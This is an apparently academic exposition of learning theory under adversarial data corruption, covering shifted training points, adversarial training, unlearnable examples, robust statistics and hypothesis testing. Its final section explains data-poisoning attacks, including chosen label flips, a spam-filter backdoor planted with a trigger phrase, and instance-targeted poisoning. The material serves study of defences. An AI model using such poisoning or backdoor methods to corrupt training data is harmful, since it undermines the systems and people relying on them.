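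## What if every training point may be moved a little?

So far, every adversary has altered a fraction η of the data. The adversary in this section may move every training point by a distance of at most r but may not change the labels. The learner knows r, and its error is still measured on clean data.

Bounds in η give no guarantee against this adversary. Suppose points are uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, and the adversary rounds each one to the nearest hundredth. No point moves by more than 0.005, but the rounded points occupy only 1,001 positions, which together have probability zero under the clean distribution. The total variation distance between the clean and rounded distributions is therefore 100%, and at η = 100% the bounds allow any error.

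A better measure here is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the smallest r for which one distribution can be turned into the other by moving no mass further than r. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) contrasts slight shifts of every point with the outliers of Huber contamination. It shows that the sample mean is still an optimal estimate of the mean under slight shifts, although a single distant outlier can ruin it.

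### A guarantee from neighbouring points

Suppose the adversary has moved a clean point x, with label y, to x′. Define the robust error of a classifier h as the share of observed examples for which h gives the wrong label somewhere within r of x′. If h mislabels x, the example counts towards the robust error, because x itself lies within r of x′. Hence

clean error of h ≤ robust error of h on the observed data.

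Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove this inequality and propose choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error.

To see how well that works, consider the robust error of the true rule t. An example counts towards it only if t gives a different label at some point z within r of x′. Since x is also within r of x′, the points x and z are at most 2r apart, and the true boundary runs between them. If h has the lowest robust error in a class that contains t, then

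clean error of h ≤ robust error of h ≤ robust error of t ≤ mass within 2r of the true boundary.

If this band is empty, the learner makes no error, no matter how the adversary moves the points. The learner doesn't know the mass of the band, but it can compute the robust error of its own classifier and report that as a guarantee. With a finite sample, it must add an allowance for sampling error. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) calculate this allowance for support vector machines and neural networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*.

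Some error is unavoidable when the band has mass. Let a and b be two points 2r apart, each with mass β/2, and put the remaining mass far away. Consider two rules that agree everywhere except at these points, where one labels a as − and b as + and the other does the reverse. The adversary moves both points to their midpoint, so the learner sees equal numbers of + and − there whichever rule is true. As with flipped labels, a learner that must output one of the two rules risks an error of β, the whole mass of the band. Even a learner that may output any kind of classifier cannot guarantee an error below β/2.

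### Thresholds on a line

In this example, the points are again uniform from −5 to 5, the true threshold is 0, and r = 0.5. The band runs from −1 to 1 and contains 20% of the mass. For a threshold θ, the robust error is the mass of + points observed below θ + 0.5 plus the mass of − points observed above θ − 0.5. The table compares the learner that minimises robust error with the ordinary minimum-disagreement rule. When several thresholds tie, the table shows the largest clean error among them.

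| How the adversary moves the points | Minimum-disagreement thresholds | Largest clean error | Thresholds with lowest robust error | Largest clean error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0% | −0.5 to 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| All points right by 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 0 to 1 | 10% | 10% |
| + points between 0 and 1 left by 0.5, all others right by 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 15% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
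| + points between 0 and 2 left by 0.5, all others right by 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 5% | −1 to 2 | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the robust learner may choose a threshold of 2, which makes its error equal to the 20% bound. The ordinary rule's error never exceeds 15% in this example. All − points stay at or below 0.5, so the rule can choose a higher threshold only if it passes no + points, and + points that start just above 1 can't move beyond about 1.5. Guarding against shifts therefore doesn't always help. In all four cases, a robust learner that breaks ties in favour of fewer disagreements has an error of at most 10%.

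Knowing the location distribution would help even more. The adversary doesn't change the labels, so exactly half are still +. A learner that knows the points were originally uniform from −5 to 5 can conclude that the threshold is at 0.

### Many small shifts add up

The ordinary rule works well on a line because points can move along only one dimension. With many features, an adversary can completely change which classifier fits the data best by shifting each feature slightly. Tao and colleagues show this with one strong feature and d weak ones. In an example labelled +, the strong feature has mean 1 and each weak feature has a small mean w. In an example labelled −, the means are −1 and −w. All the features have independent normal noise. The adversary may change each feature by up to 2w.

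On clean data, the best classifier uses all the features. The adversary shifts every weak feature by 2w towards the opposite label, so that its mean in + examples becomes −w. The best classifier for the shifted data then counts the weak features in the wrong direction. A robust learner ignores them, because a shift of 2w is enough to reverse any feature whose mean is only w from zero. With w = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the errors on clean data are:

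| Weak features | Best classifier for clean data | Best classifier for shifted data | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.7% | 19.5% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 40,000 | 1.3% | 91.0% | 15.9% |

Changing each feature by one fiftieth of a standard deviation is thus enough to make the ordinary classifier much worse than guessing. The robust classifier avoids this but gains nothing from the weak features. The adversary could instead exaggerate the weak features, raising their means to 3w, so that the learner relies on them too much. Tao and colleagues prove that this always does less damage than reversing them.

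### Experiments on images

Adversarial training is the usual way to reduce robust error in neural networks. At each step, the program searches within distance r of every training image for the change that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. Researchers developed this method to defend against attacks made after training.

Tao and colleagues tested slight changes to every training image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Six attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. After ordinary training, accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%, depending on the attack. Adversarial training with the same radius restored it to between 82.8% and 86.7%, while adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped. One of the most damaging attacks took six seconds to prepare. It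 gave each category its own fixed random pattern and added that pattern to all the category's images, so the network learned to recognise the patterns instead of the objects.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to 85.2% even when nobody had tampered with the data. When Tao and colleagues varied the radius, setting it too small left much of the damage in place, and setting it too large reduced accuracy slightly.

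Later work has used such shifts to protect data. People who don't want companies to train on their photographs can publish slightly altered versions, known as unlearnable examples. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that in 2022 a method called REM defeated adversarial training, which it was designed to withstand. Measurements in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) show that REM's success depends on the training radius. The same paper introduces MI-UE, a method that makes the network's internal features more similar for images of the same category. Both methods change pixel values by at most 8/255, and the table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

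| Radius used in adversarial training | Trained on clean images | Trained on REM images | Trained on MI-UE images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.5% | 22.9% | 10.0% |
| 2/255 | 92.0% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 6/255 | 87.5% | 81.9% | 45.6% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 70.6% |

Adversarial training at the full radius removes the effect of REM but only part of the effect of MI-UE. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the clean error is no larger than the robust error. The robust error may be large, and adversarial training minimises it only approximately. Cruder defences can work better in practice. With one based on image compression, accuracy was 81.4% on MI-UE images and 82.7% on clean ones.

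Unlearnable examples are also much weaker when the training set contains clean images. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a network on equal numbers of clean CIFAR-10 images and images altered by an earlier method. It reached 92.5% accuracy, slightly above the 91.2% from training on the clean half alone. Their own method lowered accuracy to 69.7%.

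Their method moves points to raise the Bayes error, the smallest error that any classifier can have on a given distribution, and they prove that it raises an estimate of this error for the altered data. But a high error on altered data does not guarantee one on clean data. In the last row of the threshold table, for example, every threshold disagrees with at least 10% of the observed labels, yet the minimum-disagreement rule has a clean error of at most 5%. The proof therefore explains why the altered data are hard to fit, but the evidence of harm on clean images comes from the experiments.

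### Why regularisation protects against shifts

A linear classifier predicts + when ⟨w, x⟩ + b is positive and − otherwise, where w is now a vector of feature weights and b is a number. An observed point counts towards the classifier's robust error unless it is on the correct side of the boundary and more than r away from it. Minimising robust error therefore means looking for a boundary with few points close to it.

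Support vector machines pursue a similar aim using hinge loss, which for an example with label +1 or −1 is

max(1 − y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), 0).

A support vector machine minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of w. The penalty is an example of regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions, and people usually justify it as a protection against fitting chance patterns in the sample. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, show that it is also exactly what a learner needs to guard against shifted points. Suppose that no linear classifier separates the two labels perfectly, and that an adversary may move the points by distances that add up to at most c. Then, for every w and b,

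largest total hinge loss after the shifts = total hinge loss on the observed points + c‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The classifier that is best against the worst shifts is therefore the one that an ordinary regularised machine finds.

The proof starts with an upper bound. Moving a point by a distance s changes ⟨w, x⟩ by at most s‖w‖, so shifts that total c add at most c‖w‖ to the loss. The adversary can reach this bound by moving one misclassified point the full distance c in the worst direction, because that point's hinge loss grows by ‖w‖ per unit moved. Such a point exists because the data are not separable. For example, with one feature, w = 2 and b = 0, a + point at −0.1 has a loss of 1.2. Moving it left by 0.3 raises the loss to 1.8, an increase of 0.3 × 2.

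In this result, the points share one budget, whereas the adversary of this section may move each point by r. Against the latter, the worst-case loss of an example is

max(1 + r‖w‖ − y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), 0),

so the learner demands a larger margin from every point. For m points, the total is at most the ordinary loss plus mr‖w‖. A regularised machine with c = mr therefore also limits the damage from separate shifts, but it may be too cautious. With 1,000 points and r = 0.01, c is 10, which also protects against an adversary that moves a single point by 10 units.

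Xu and colleagues make the opposite comparison. To cover every way of sharing a total budget c, a model with separate limits must let each of the m points move by c, for a total of mc. They consider this far too pessimistic for neutral noise, because it allows all the points to move in a harmful direction at once. Their result also suggests matching the penalty to the noise. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so a penalty that accounts for differences in noise between features may work better when some are noisier than others.

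They also use the equivalence to explain why regularised machines work well on new data when nobody has moved any points. In a large enough sample, one can pair nearly every test point with a nearby training point that has the same label. The test set is then almost a shifted copy of the training set, so a classifier that tolerates small shifts performs about equally well on both.

### When the adversary moves the test points instead

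An adversary that attacks a finished classifier moves fresh points before the classifier labels them. The classifier's adversarial error is the probability that it gives the wrong label to some position within r of a fresh point. This is robust error, measured on clean data instead of the observed training data.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a formula for the lowest adversarial error that any classifier can achieve. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of the points labelled + and −, and suppose that both labels are equally common. Match the mass of p₊ with the mass of p₋, at a cost of 1 for each unit of mass whose partner is more than 2r away and 0 for the rest. If D is the lowest possible total cost, then

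lowest adversarial error = ½(1 − D).

This is an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving mass. Matched points at most 2r apart are harmful because the adversary can move either of them to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two. A share 1 − D of the mass is matched this way, so the error is at least (1 − D)/2. Pydi and Jog prove that a suitable classifier can reach this bound. When r = 0, D is the total variation distance between p₊ and p₋. Their paper *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the formula to labels of unequal frequency.

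For two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0 when r is below 1. Its adversarial error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − r. This error is 15.9% at r = 0, where it comes entirely from the overlap of the two distributions, and 30.9% at r = 0.5. For r ≥ 1, the error is 50% because the adversary can match every point of one class with a point of the other.

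Moving the training points does not force the same error on the learner. If the adversary moves all of them right by 0.5, the best threshold for the observed data is 0.5, and its error on clean points is 18.8%. The difference is clearer when a perfect rule exists, as in the example with uniform points. There, the true threshold has an adversarial error of 10% at r = 0.5, because 10% of the mass lies within 0.5 of the boundary. But a learner that finds this threshold despite the shifted training data makes no error on clean points.

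The formula still applies to the robust error on the training data. With the observed distributions of + and − points in place of the clean ones, ½(1 − D) is the smallest error guarantee that any classifier can obtain from those data by this method. In the last row of the threshold table, 40% of each class has a partner within a distance of 1. D is therefore 60%, and the formula gives the 20% shown there, so no classifier outside the class of thresholds would have a better guarantee.

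The matching argument also shows when shifted training data become useless. With the two normal distributions and r = 1, an adversary can move every + point left by 1 and every − point right by 1, which gives both classes the same distribution, centered at 0. The adversary could produce the same data if the + points had mean −1 and the − points had mean 1. A learner that must allow for both possibilities can't guarantee an error below 50%.

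## How do these bounds compare with robust statistics?

Robust statistics is the study of how well one can estimate a quantity, such as a mean, when a fraction η of the data may be completely wrong. It dates from the 1960s, about twenty years before learning theorists began studying malicious noise. With its general tools, one can prove the 2η bound for fixed classifiers in a few lines. These tools also show why the same corruption can harm an estimated mean far more than a classifier.

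### How far apart can two answers be?

Suppose that the true distribution belongs to a known family, such as all normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The adversary replaces it with any distribution at total variation distance at most η. The statistician sees only the replacement, in unlimited quantity, and wants to know some feature of the original. The modulus of continuity measures how hard this is:

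ω(δ) = the largest difference between the answers for two members of the family whose total variation distance is at most δ.

Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, studied the minimum-distance estimator, which can be applied to any family. It finds the member closest to the observed data and gives the answer for that member. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) gives a short proof that the estimator's error is at most ω(2η). The true distribution is within η of the data, and the chosen member is at least as close to the data, so by the triangle inequality the two are within 2η of each other and their answers differ by at most ω(2η). The statistician doesn't need to know η to use this estimator.

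No other estimator can do much better. If two members of the family are 2η apart, their average is at distance η from each. The adversary can therefore produce this average whichever member is true, and the statistician must give the same answer in both cases. If differences between answers obey the triangle inequality, that answer is wrong in at least one case by at least half the difference between the two correct answers. The best possible error therefore lies between ½ω(2η) and ω(2η). Donoho and Liu likewise state that every estimator that is correct on clean data is at least half as sensitive to contamination as the minimum-distance estimator.

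When the answer is a single number, a statistician who knows η can achieve the lower end of this range. All members of the family within η of the data are within 2η of one another, so their answers lie in an interval of length ω(2η). The statistician can choose the midpoint of that interval, which is off by at most ω(2η)/2.

### The modulus for a classifier

In classification, each member of the family combines a location distribution with a rule from the class. Take two members with rules c₁ and c₂ whose labelled distributions are within 2η, and let D be the region where the rules disagree. Consider the probability that a point falls in D and has the label c₁ gives it. Under the first member, this is the mass of D, and under the second it is zero. These probabilities differ by at most 2η, so D has mass at most 2η under the first location distribution. Swapping the roles of the two members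 gives the same bound under the second.

Hence ω(2η) ≤ 2η, and the minimum-distance estimator has an error of at most 2η, the bound that counting contradicted labels gave directly.

This estimator is the minimum-disagreement rule. For any rule c, the distance from the observed distribution to the closest clean distribution labelled by c equals the share of observed labels that c contradicts. The distance is at least this share because a distribution labelled by c contains none of the contradicting examples, and relabelling those examples produces a distribution at exactly this distance. The closest member of the family is therefore labelled by the rule with the fewest disagreements.

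If the learner knows the location distribution, the distance also reflects points the adversary has moved. Let T(c) be the total variation distance between the observed data and the clean data that c would produce. The event that best separates the two consists of all examples that contradict c or lie in some region A. T(c) therefore equals the error allowance that Blanc's learner for a known location distribution gives each candidate c. If c is the true classifier, that learner's error is at most T(c), while the minimum-distance estimator guarantees only an error of at most 2T(c).

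The factor of two between the bounds comes from the familiar difference between fixed and randomised classifiers. At a point with large probability mass, only a randomised classifier can give an answer halfway between + and −, by tossing a coin. If the location distribution is unknown, even randomising guarantees only 3η/2 in general.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the modulus badly overstates the error. At η = 10%, suppose that the learner knows the truth is one of two models:

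| Position of the points | Mass if the threshold is at 1 | Mass if the threshold is at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 40% |

The labelled distributions are 20% apart, and choosing the wrong threshold gives 20% error. But a threshold at 2 misclassifies only 2% of the mass in either case. This is less than half the modulus, which is possible because error under each model is measured with that model's own location distribution, so the triangle inequality fails. Making the light points lighter can make this gap arbitrarily large.

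### The modulus for a mean

Without assumptions about the family of distributions, the modulus for a mean is infinite. A distribution that always gives 0 and one that gives M with probability 2η and 0 otherwise are 2η apart, but their means differ by 2ηM, which can be arbitrarily large. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, conclude that without such assumptions, no amount of data can bound the error.

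A limit on the variance is enough to change this. Two distributions at distance δ have a common part, which one can obtain from either by deleting a fraction δ of its mass and rescaling the rest. If the standard deviation is at most 1, deleting a fraction δ moves the mean by at most √(δ/(1 − δ)). The two means therefore differ by at most twice that, and so

ω(2η) ≤ 2√(2η/(1 − 2η)).

For small η, this is of order √η. Zhu and colleagues call a distribution resilient if deleting a small fraction of it barely changes its mean, and they build their general theory on this property.

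The bound is exact. For example, at η = 10%, suppose one distribution gives 2.5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, and the other gives −2.5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. Both have standard deviation 1, and they are 20% apart. Their means are 0.5 and −0.5, so they differ by 1, which equals the bound.

For normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the modulus is much smaller. If the means differ by Δ, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this equal to 2η gives

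ω(2η) = 2Φ⁻¹(½ + η),

which is about 5η when η is small. The sample median achieves half of this with unlimited data. By altering a fraction η of the data, an adversary can move the median only as far as the points that have a fraction ½ + η of the clean distribution on one side, and these lie Φ⁻¹(½ + η) from the mean. The median is therefore optimal here.

The table gives ω(2η) for each problem, with differences between means in standard deviations:

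| η | Classifier | Mean of a normal distribution | Mean, standard deviation at most 1 | Mean, no assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.005 | 0.09 | Unlimited |
| 1% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.29 | Unlimited |
| 10% | 20% | 0.51 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

Reducing the noise level by a factor of 100 reduces the modulus by about the same factor for a classifier or for the mean of a normal distribution. If we only know a bound on the distribution's variance, the modulus for the mean falls by a factor of about 11.

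Other assumptions lead to rates in between. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of order η^(1−1/k) when the k-th central moment is bounded, and of order η log(1/η) for log-concave distributions with standard deviation 1. Zhu and colleagues show that the rate is η√log(1/η) when the tails are at least as light as those of a normal distribution but the shape is otherwise unknown. A truncated mean, which discards a small fraction of the largest and smallest observations, achieves all these rates, but the statistician must know roughly how many to discard.

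Classification needs none of these assumptions because its errors are bounded. A misclassified point adds only its own probability to the error, however far it lies from the others. A mean becomes equally easy to estimate if every observation must lie between 0 and 1, because two distributions within 2η of each other then have means that differ by at most 2η. The learner does need the true rule to belong to the class, because otherwise it could not rule out a different labelling wherever clean data are sparse.

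### From distributions to samples

Minimum-distance estimation needs a modified distance for finite samples, because the total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is 100%, as it was for the rounded points in the previous section. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the distribution and the sample only on a limited collection of events. For a mean in d dimensions, they use events of the form "the point lies beyond a given boundary in a given direction". If the collection has VC dimension v, sampling n observations adds a term of order √(v/n) to the effective noise level. The minimum-disagreement rule similarly uses only the events "c contradicts the label" for rules c in the class.

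The choice of distance also affects how an estimator behaves when there is little corruption. In *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators* (1988), Donoho and Liu show that for data close to a normal distribution, some minimum-distance estimators, including ones based on total variation, can have very large variance or fail to converge to the right answer.

Computation is difficult in both fields. For a d-dimensional normal distribution with unit variance in every direction, the best possible error in estimating the mean is of order η, whatever the dimension. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error can grow to order η√d. They describe an estimator that achieves order η by checking the median in a large set of directions, but its running time grows exponentially with d. The Tukey median also achieves order η, but it is NP-hard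 to compute in general. Fast methods whose error does not grow with the dimension appeared only in the past decade or so.

### Huber's test between two contaminated models

Sometimes a statistician only has to decide which of two known distributions, P₀ or P₁, produced the data. With clean data, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of all the observations, where p₀ and p₁ are the densities, and chooses P₁ if the product is large enough. A single outlier can ruin this test. If P₀ and P₁ are normal with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the ratio at x is e^(2x), so one planted observation at 10 cancels ten clean ones at −1.

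*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) finds the test with the best worst-case performance when the true distribution may be anywhere in a neighbourhood of P₀ or P₁. It is the best test between Q₀ and Q₁, the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. Q₀ and Q₁ are called the least favourable pair.

Suppose the adversary can add outliers up to a fraction η of the data. If P₀ is true, it does most harm by planting them where the observations look most like P₁. It tops up the density there until the ratio has fallen to a constant c:

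q₀(x) = (1 − η)p₀(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) < c,
q₀(x) = (1 − η)p₁(x)/c elsewhere.

Here c is the value that makes the planted mass equal η. If P₁ is true, the adversary does the reverse, which puts a lower limit on the ratio. The ratio q₁/q₀ equals p₁/p₀ between the two limits and is constant beyond them, so Huber's test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test with the ratios clipped at these limits. For the two normal distributions at η = 10%, the limits are about 4 and ¼. With clipping, a planted observation at 10 cancels only one honest observation at −1.

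Huber's result covers two fully specified models. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* extends the least favourable pair to densities between given upper and lower bounds. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends the approach to tests between sets of distributions. Its tests remain valid even if the statistician uses the data collected so far to decide when to stop.

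### What the learner and the adversary know

Classification with two candidate rules is a special case of Huber's problem if the learner knows the location distribution. For example, thresholds at 0 and 2 on the line from −5 to 5 disagree on 20% of the mass. On clean data, one label between 0 and 2 identifies the correct rule, because the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite. If the adversary adds outliers at η = 10%, then in the worst case correct labels in that interval have mass 18% and planted ones 10%. Each label there favours the rule it agrees with by only 1.8 to 1, and labels elsewhere carry no information. If the test treats the two rules alike, Huber's test is a majority vote among the labels in the disputed interval, so it picks the rule with fewer disagreements.

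With enough data this vote finds the true rule. It fails once the disputed mass falls to η/(1 − η), because the adversary can then match every correct label with a wrong one. At that point the two least favourable distributions are identical, and both clipping limits equal 1. Huber's problem has no useful solution at or below this threshold, which is where the learner's problem studied by Caramanis and Mannor begins.

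The two problems also differ in what each side knows. Huber's statistician knows η and both models in full, and the adversary's outliers depend on which model is true. Caramanis and Mannor's learner may not know the location distribution, while their adversary knows it and tailors the corruption to that learner.

In Huber's setting, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Jin and Lai, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, find a similar balance when the adversary sees an observation and may move it a limited distance. If both hypotheses are equally likely, the smallest error probability is

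½(1 − total variation distance between the two distributions after the attack),

so the adversary tries to make these distributions as similar as possible. Jin and Lai also consider an adversary that does not know which hypothesis is true and must treat any given observation the same way in both cases. For a flip-only adversary at a heavy point, such ignorance costs nothing, because flipping half of the labels there at random works equally well whichever rule is true.

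### Adding, removing and replacing data

Huber contamination only adds data, while total-variation corruption can also remove data. Diakonikolas and Kane show how far apart two models can be while each kind of adversary can still make them look the same. Suppose the models are at total-variation distance δ, so they share a common part of mass 1 − δ.

An adversary that can only remove data must reduce both models to this common part, which requires δ ≤ η. One that can only add data adds to each model the part that only the other has. The added mass is then δ/(1 + δ) of the total, so this requires δ ≤ η/(1 − η). An adversary that can replace data turns both models into their average, which requires δ ≤ 2η.

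Evaluating the modulus at these distances for η = 10% gives the largest difference between two models that the adversary can make indistinguishable:

| What the adversary may do | Largest distance δ | Classifier | Mean of a normal distribution | Mean, standard deviation at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove data | 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Add data | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Replace data | 20% | 20% | 0.51 | 1.00 |

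The classifier column reproduces the classical bounds for fixed classifiers, which are η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. It adds a bound of η for an adversary that only removes data. In that case every surviving label is correct, so the minimum-disagreement rule can be wrong only in a region the adversary has emptied, and such a region has mass at most η.

The difference between adding and removing points is much greater for the ordinary sample mean. One added outlier can move the mean any distance, while removing a point has a large effect only if the clean sample already contained extreme values.

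### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

The bounds so far concern an oblivious adversary, which commits to a corrupted distribution in advance, whereas an adaptive adversary sees the clean sample first. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that the two are nearly equivalent if the algorithm is run on a random part of a larger sample.

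Their theorem covers any corruption in which changing one example into another has a fixed price, possibly infinite, and the adversary has a budget for the average price per example. Both adversaries must have the same prices and the same budget. Suppose an algorithm uses n examples, and the adversary can turn each example into at most k different ones, counting the example itself. The learner collects a number of examples of order

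n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴

and passes n of them, chosen at random, to the algorithm. Then for any property of the output, such as an error above 10%, the highest probability that the adaptive adversary can give it is within ε of the highest that the oblivious one can achieve with n examples.

When only labels can change, k is 2, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of possible points. When whole examples can change, k is the number of possible examples. With 30 yes/no features and a label, k is 2³¹, and the formula requires 31² = 961 times as many examples as when only labels can change. The factor n⁴ makes the sample enormous in either case, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing what is possible in principle.

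An adaptive adversary can do things that no single oblivious one can. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and η is 50%. After seeing the sample, the adversary can change whichever result is less common, so that the learner sees only heads or only tails, each half of the time. No fixed distribution of independent tosses behaves like this, but an oblivious adversary can produce the same effect by first picking "all heads" or "all tails" at random. Blanc and Valiant prove that a random part of any adaptively corrupted sample looks almost as if the adversary had chosen at random among oblivious corruptions. At least one of these corruptions must be as harmful as their average, so seeing the sample barely helps the adversary.

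Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this for the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to N, to within a constant factor, from examples drawn uniformly from the subset. About √N examples are enough if an oblivious adversary removes data, but about N are necessary if the adversary is adaptive, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The equivalence can also fail when there are infinitely many possible examples. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result that describes a learning task which a finite sample can solve when an oblivious adversary adds data, but which no finite sample can solve when the adversary is adaptive. In practice, an algorithm reads each number to limited precision, so the set of possible examples is finite.

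In the malicious noise model, the adversary sees only the earlier examples. This places the model between the two extremes, so the theorem implies that it is equivalent to Huber contamination, up to the same increase in sample size. The median and the minimum-disagreement rule don't need the extra data, because their guarantees already hold against an adversary that sees the whole sample.

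## What do the bounds say about data-poisoning attacks?

A data-poisoning attack deliberately corrupts training data. Some attackers want to make a classifier worse in general. Others want it to mislabel particular inputs, such as their own spam, while it works normally on everything else. The bounds on average error directly limit the first kind of attack but give little protection against the second, because a classifier can be wrong on every input the attacker cares about and still have a tiny average error.

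### Attacks on the average error

Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by whether the adversary chooses its targets, and adds that a poisoner has a budget fixed in advance. He illustrates this with the earlier example of bit strings grouped into layers by their number of ones, where the adversary flips just over half of the labels in selected layers. Suppose the target error is 10% and the budget is 5.5%. If the strings have at least about 6,400 bits, no layer has more than 1% of the total probability, so the adversary can select layers whose combined probability is between 10% and 11%. The minimum-disagreement rule then mislabels every string in those layers.

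Diochnos describes such attacks as potentially catastrophic because the rule misses its error target. But the error stays below 11%, twice the budget, so the example is consistent with the 2η guarantee and comes close to its limit. By contrast, a theorem that Diochnos credits to Sloan shows that the same rule can reach any error target under malicious classification noise. In that model, the examples open to corruption are chosen at random, so the adversary could change only about 5.5% of the labels in each layer, far from a majority.

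Early experiments also found that chosen flips do much more damage than random ones. In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, ran tests on ten real data sets, using 200 training and 800 test examples from each and averaging over 60 repetitions. For support vector machines that can draw curved boundaries, flipping 20 well-chosen labels, or 10% of the training set, raised the error on many of the data sets to 50%, no better than guessing. On two artificial data sets, 20 chosen flips among 100 labels raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4% and from 5.1% to 40.8%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

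An error of 50% at η = 10% is far above 2η. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it requires plenty of data, a class that contains the true rule, and a learner that minimises disagreements. Support vector machines minimise hinge loss instead, which gives badly misfitted examples extra influence. Two hundred examples are also few for such a flexible class, and on some of the data sets the error exceeded 30% before any labels were flipped.

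*Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) measures an attack by the number of examples it alters in each class. The paper proves that support vector machines and the minimum-disagreement rule for linear classifiers are both less resilient than a linear method can be, and that adding a majority constraint to the minimum-disagreement rule makes it as resilient as possible. Counting by class matters when one class is rare. If 1,000 examples include only 40 positive ones, an attacker who relabels 20 of those alters 2% of the data but half of the positive examples. The 2η guarantee then allows an error of 4%, which is enough to misclassify every positive example.

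### Why a low average error is not enough

The same problem arises for any region of the input space whose mass p is at most η. An adversary that picks its examples can relabel everything in the region. A classifier that is wrong throughout the region and right everywhere else has error p, which is within the guarantees for fixed classifiers. If p is below η/2, this error is within every guarantee in the earlier sections.

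Suppose a spam filter learns from a million emails, of which ten contain an odd phrase and are all spam. An attacker adds 30 emails with that phrase and the label "legitimate". Although these are only 0.003% of the data, a filter that follows the majority label for the phrase now lets through every email containing it. This raises the error on ordinary mail by only 0.001 percentage points, but the attacker can put the phrase into every spam email they send.

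This is a backdoor attack, and the phrase is its trigger. The attack alters both the training data and the inputs the classifier later receives. The bounds measure error on points from the location distribution, and the attacker's emails do not come from that distribution, so the bounds do not limit the damage. If the trigger never occurs naturally, the region of inputs containing it has probability zero. A classifier that gets every triggered input wrong can then have the same average error as the true rule.

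The attack works only if the hypothesis class contains classifiers that can treat a small set of inputs as an exception. A threshold on a line cannot treat one short interval differently from the points on both sides of it, but a classifier with thousands of features can often give a rare feature its own effect.

### When the adversary knows the target

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study attacks on one input at a time. The adversary sees the clean sample and a fresh point x, then alters up to a fraction η of the sample to make the learner mislabel x. The targeted error is the probability that the attack succeeds when x is drawn from the location distribution. The adversary can choose a different corruption for each fresh point, whereas in the ordinary setting the same corruption applies to all of them.

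Knowing x lets the adversary cause more error even for thresholds. In the earlier example with a true threshold of 0 and η = 10%, the adversary could move the minimum-disagreement threshold to either 2 or −2, for an error of 20% in each case. An adversary that knows x can pick the direction that causes x to be misclassified. Every point between −2 and 2 is therefore vulnerable, and the targeted error is 40%.

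The increase is larger for richer classes. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that when the class contains the true rule, the best possible targeted error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. Their learner guarantees an error of at most 42dη, and their lower bound is dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

The factor d appears because the adversary can spend its whole budget again on each new target. With unlimited data, a simplified version of their lower-bound argument goes as follows. Take d points that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them a mass of 2η each, put the remaining mass on the last one, and choose the true labels at random. Whenever the fresh point is one of the light points, the adversary flips half of that point's labels. The labels at other points say nothing about this one,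 so any prediction is wrong with probability ½. The light points have a total mass of 2η(d − 1), so the targeted error is

η(d − 1).

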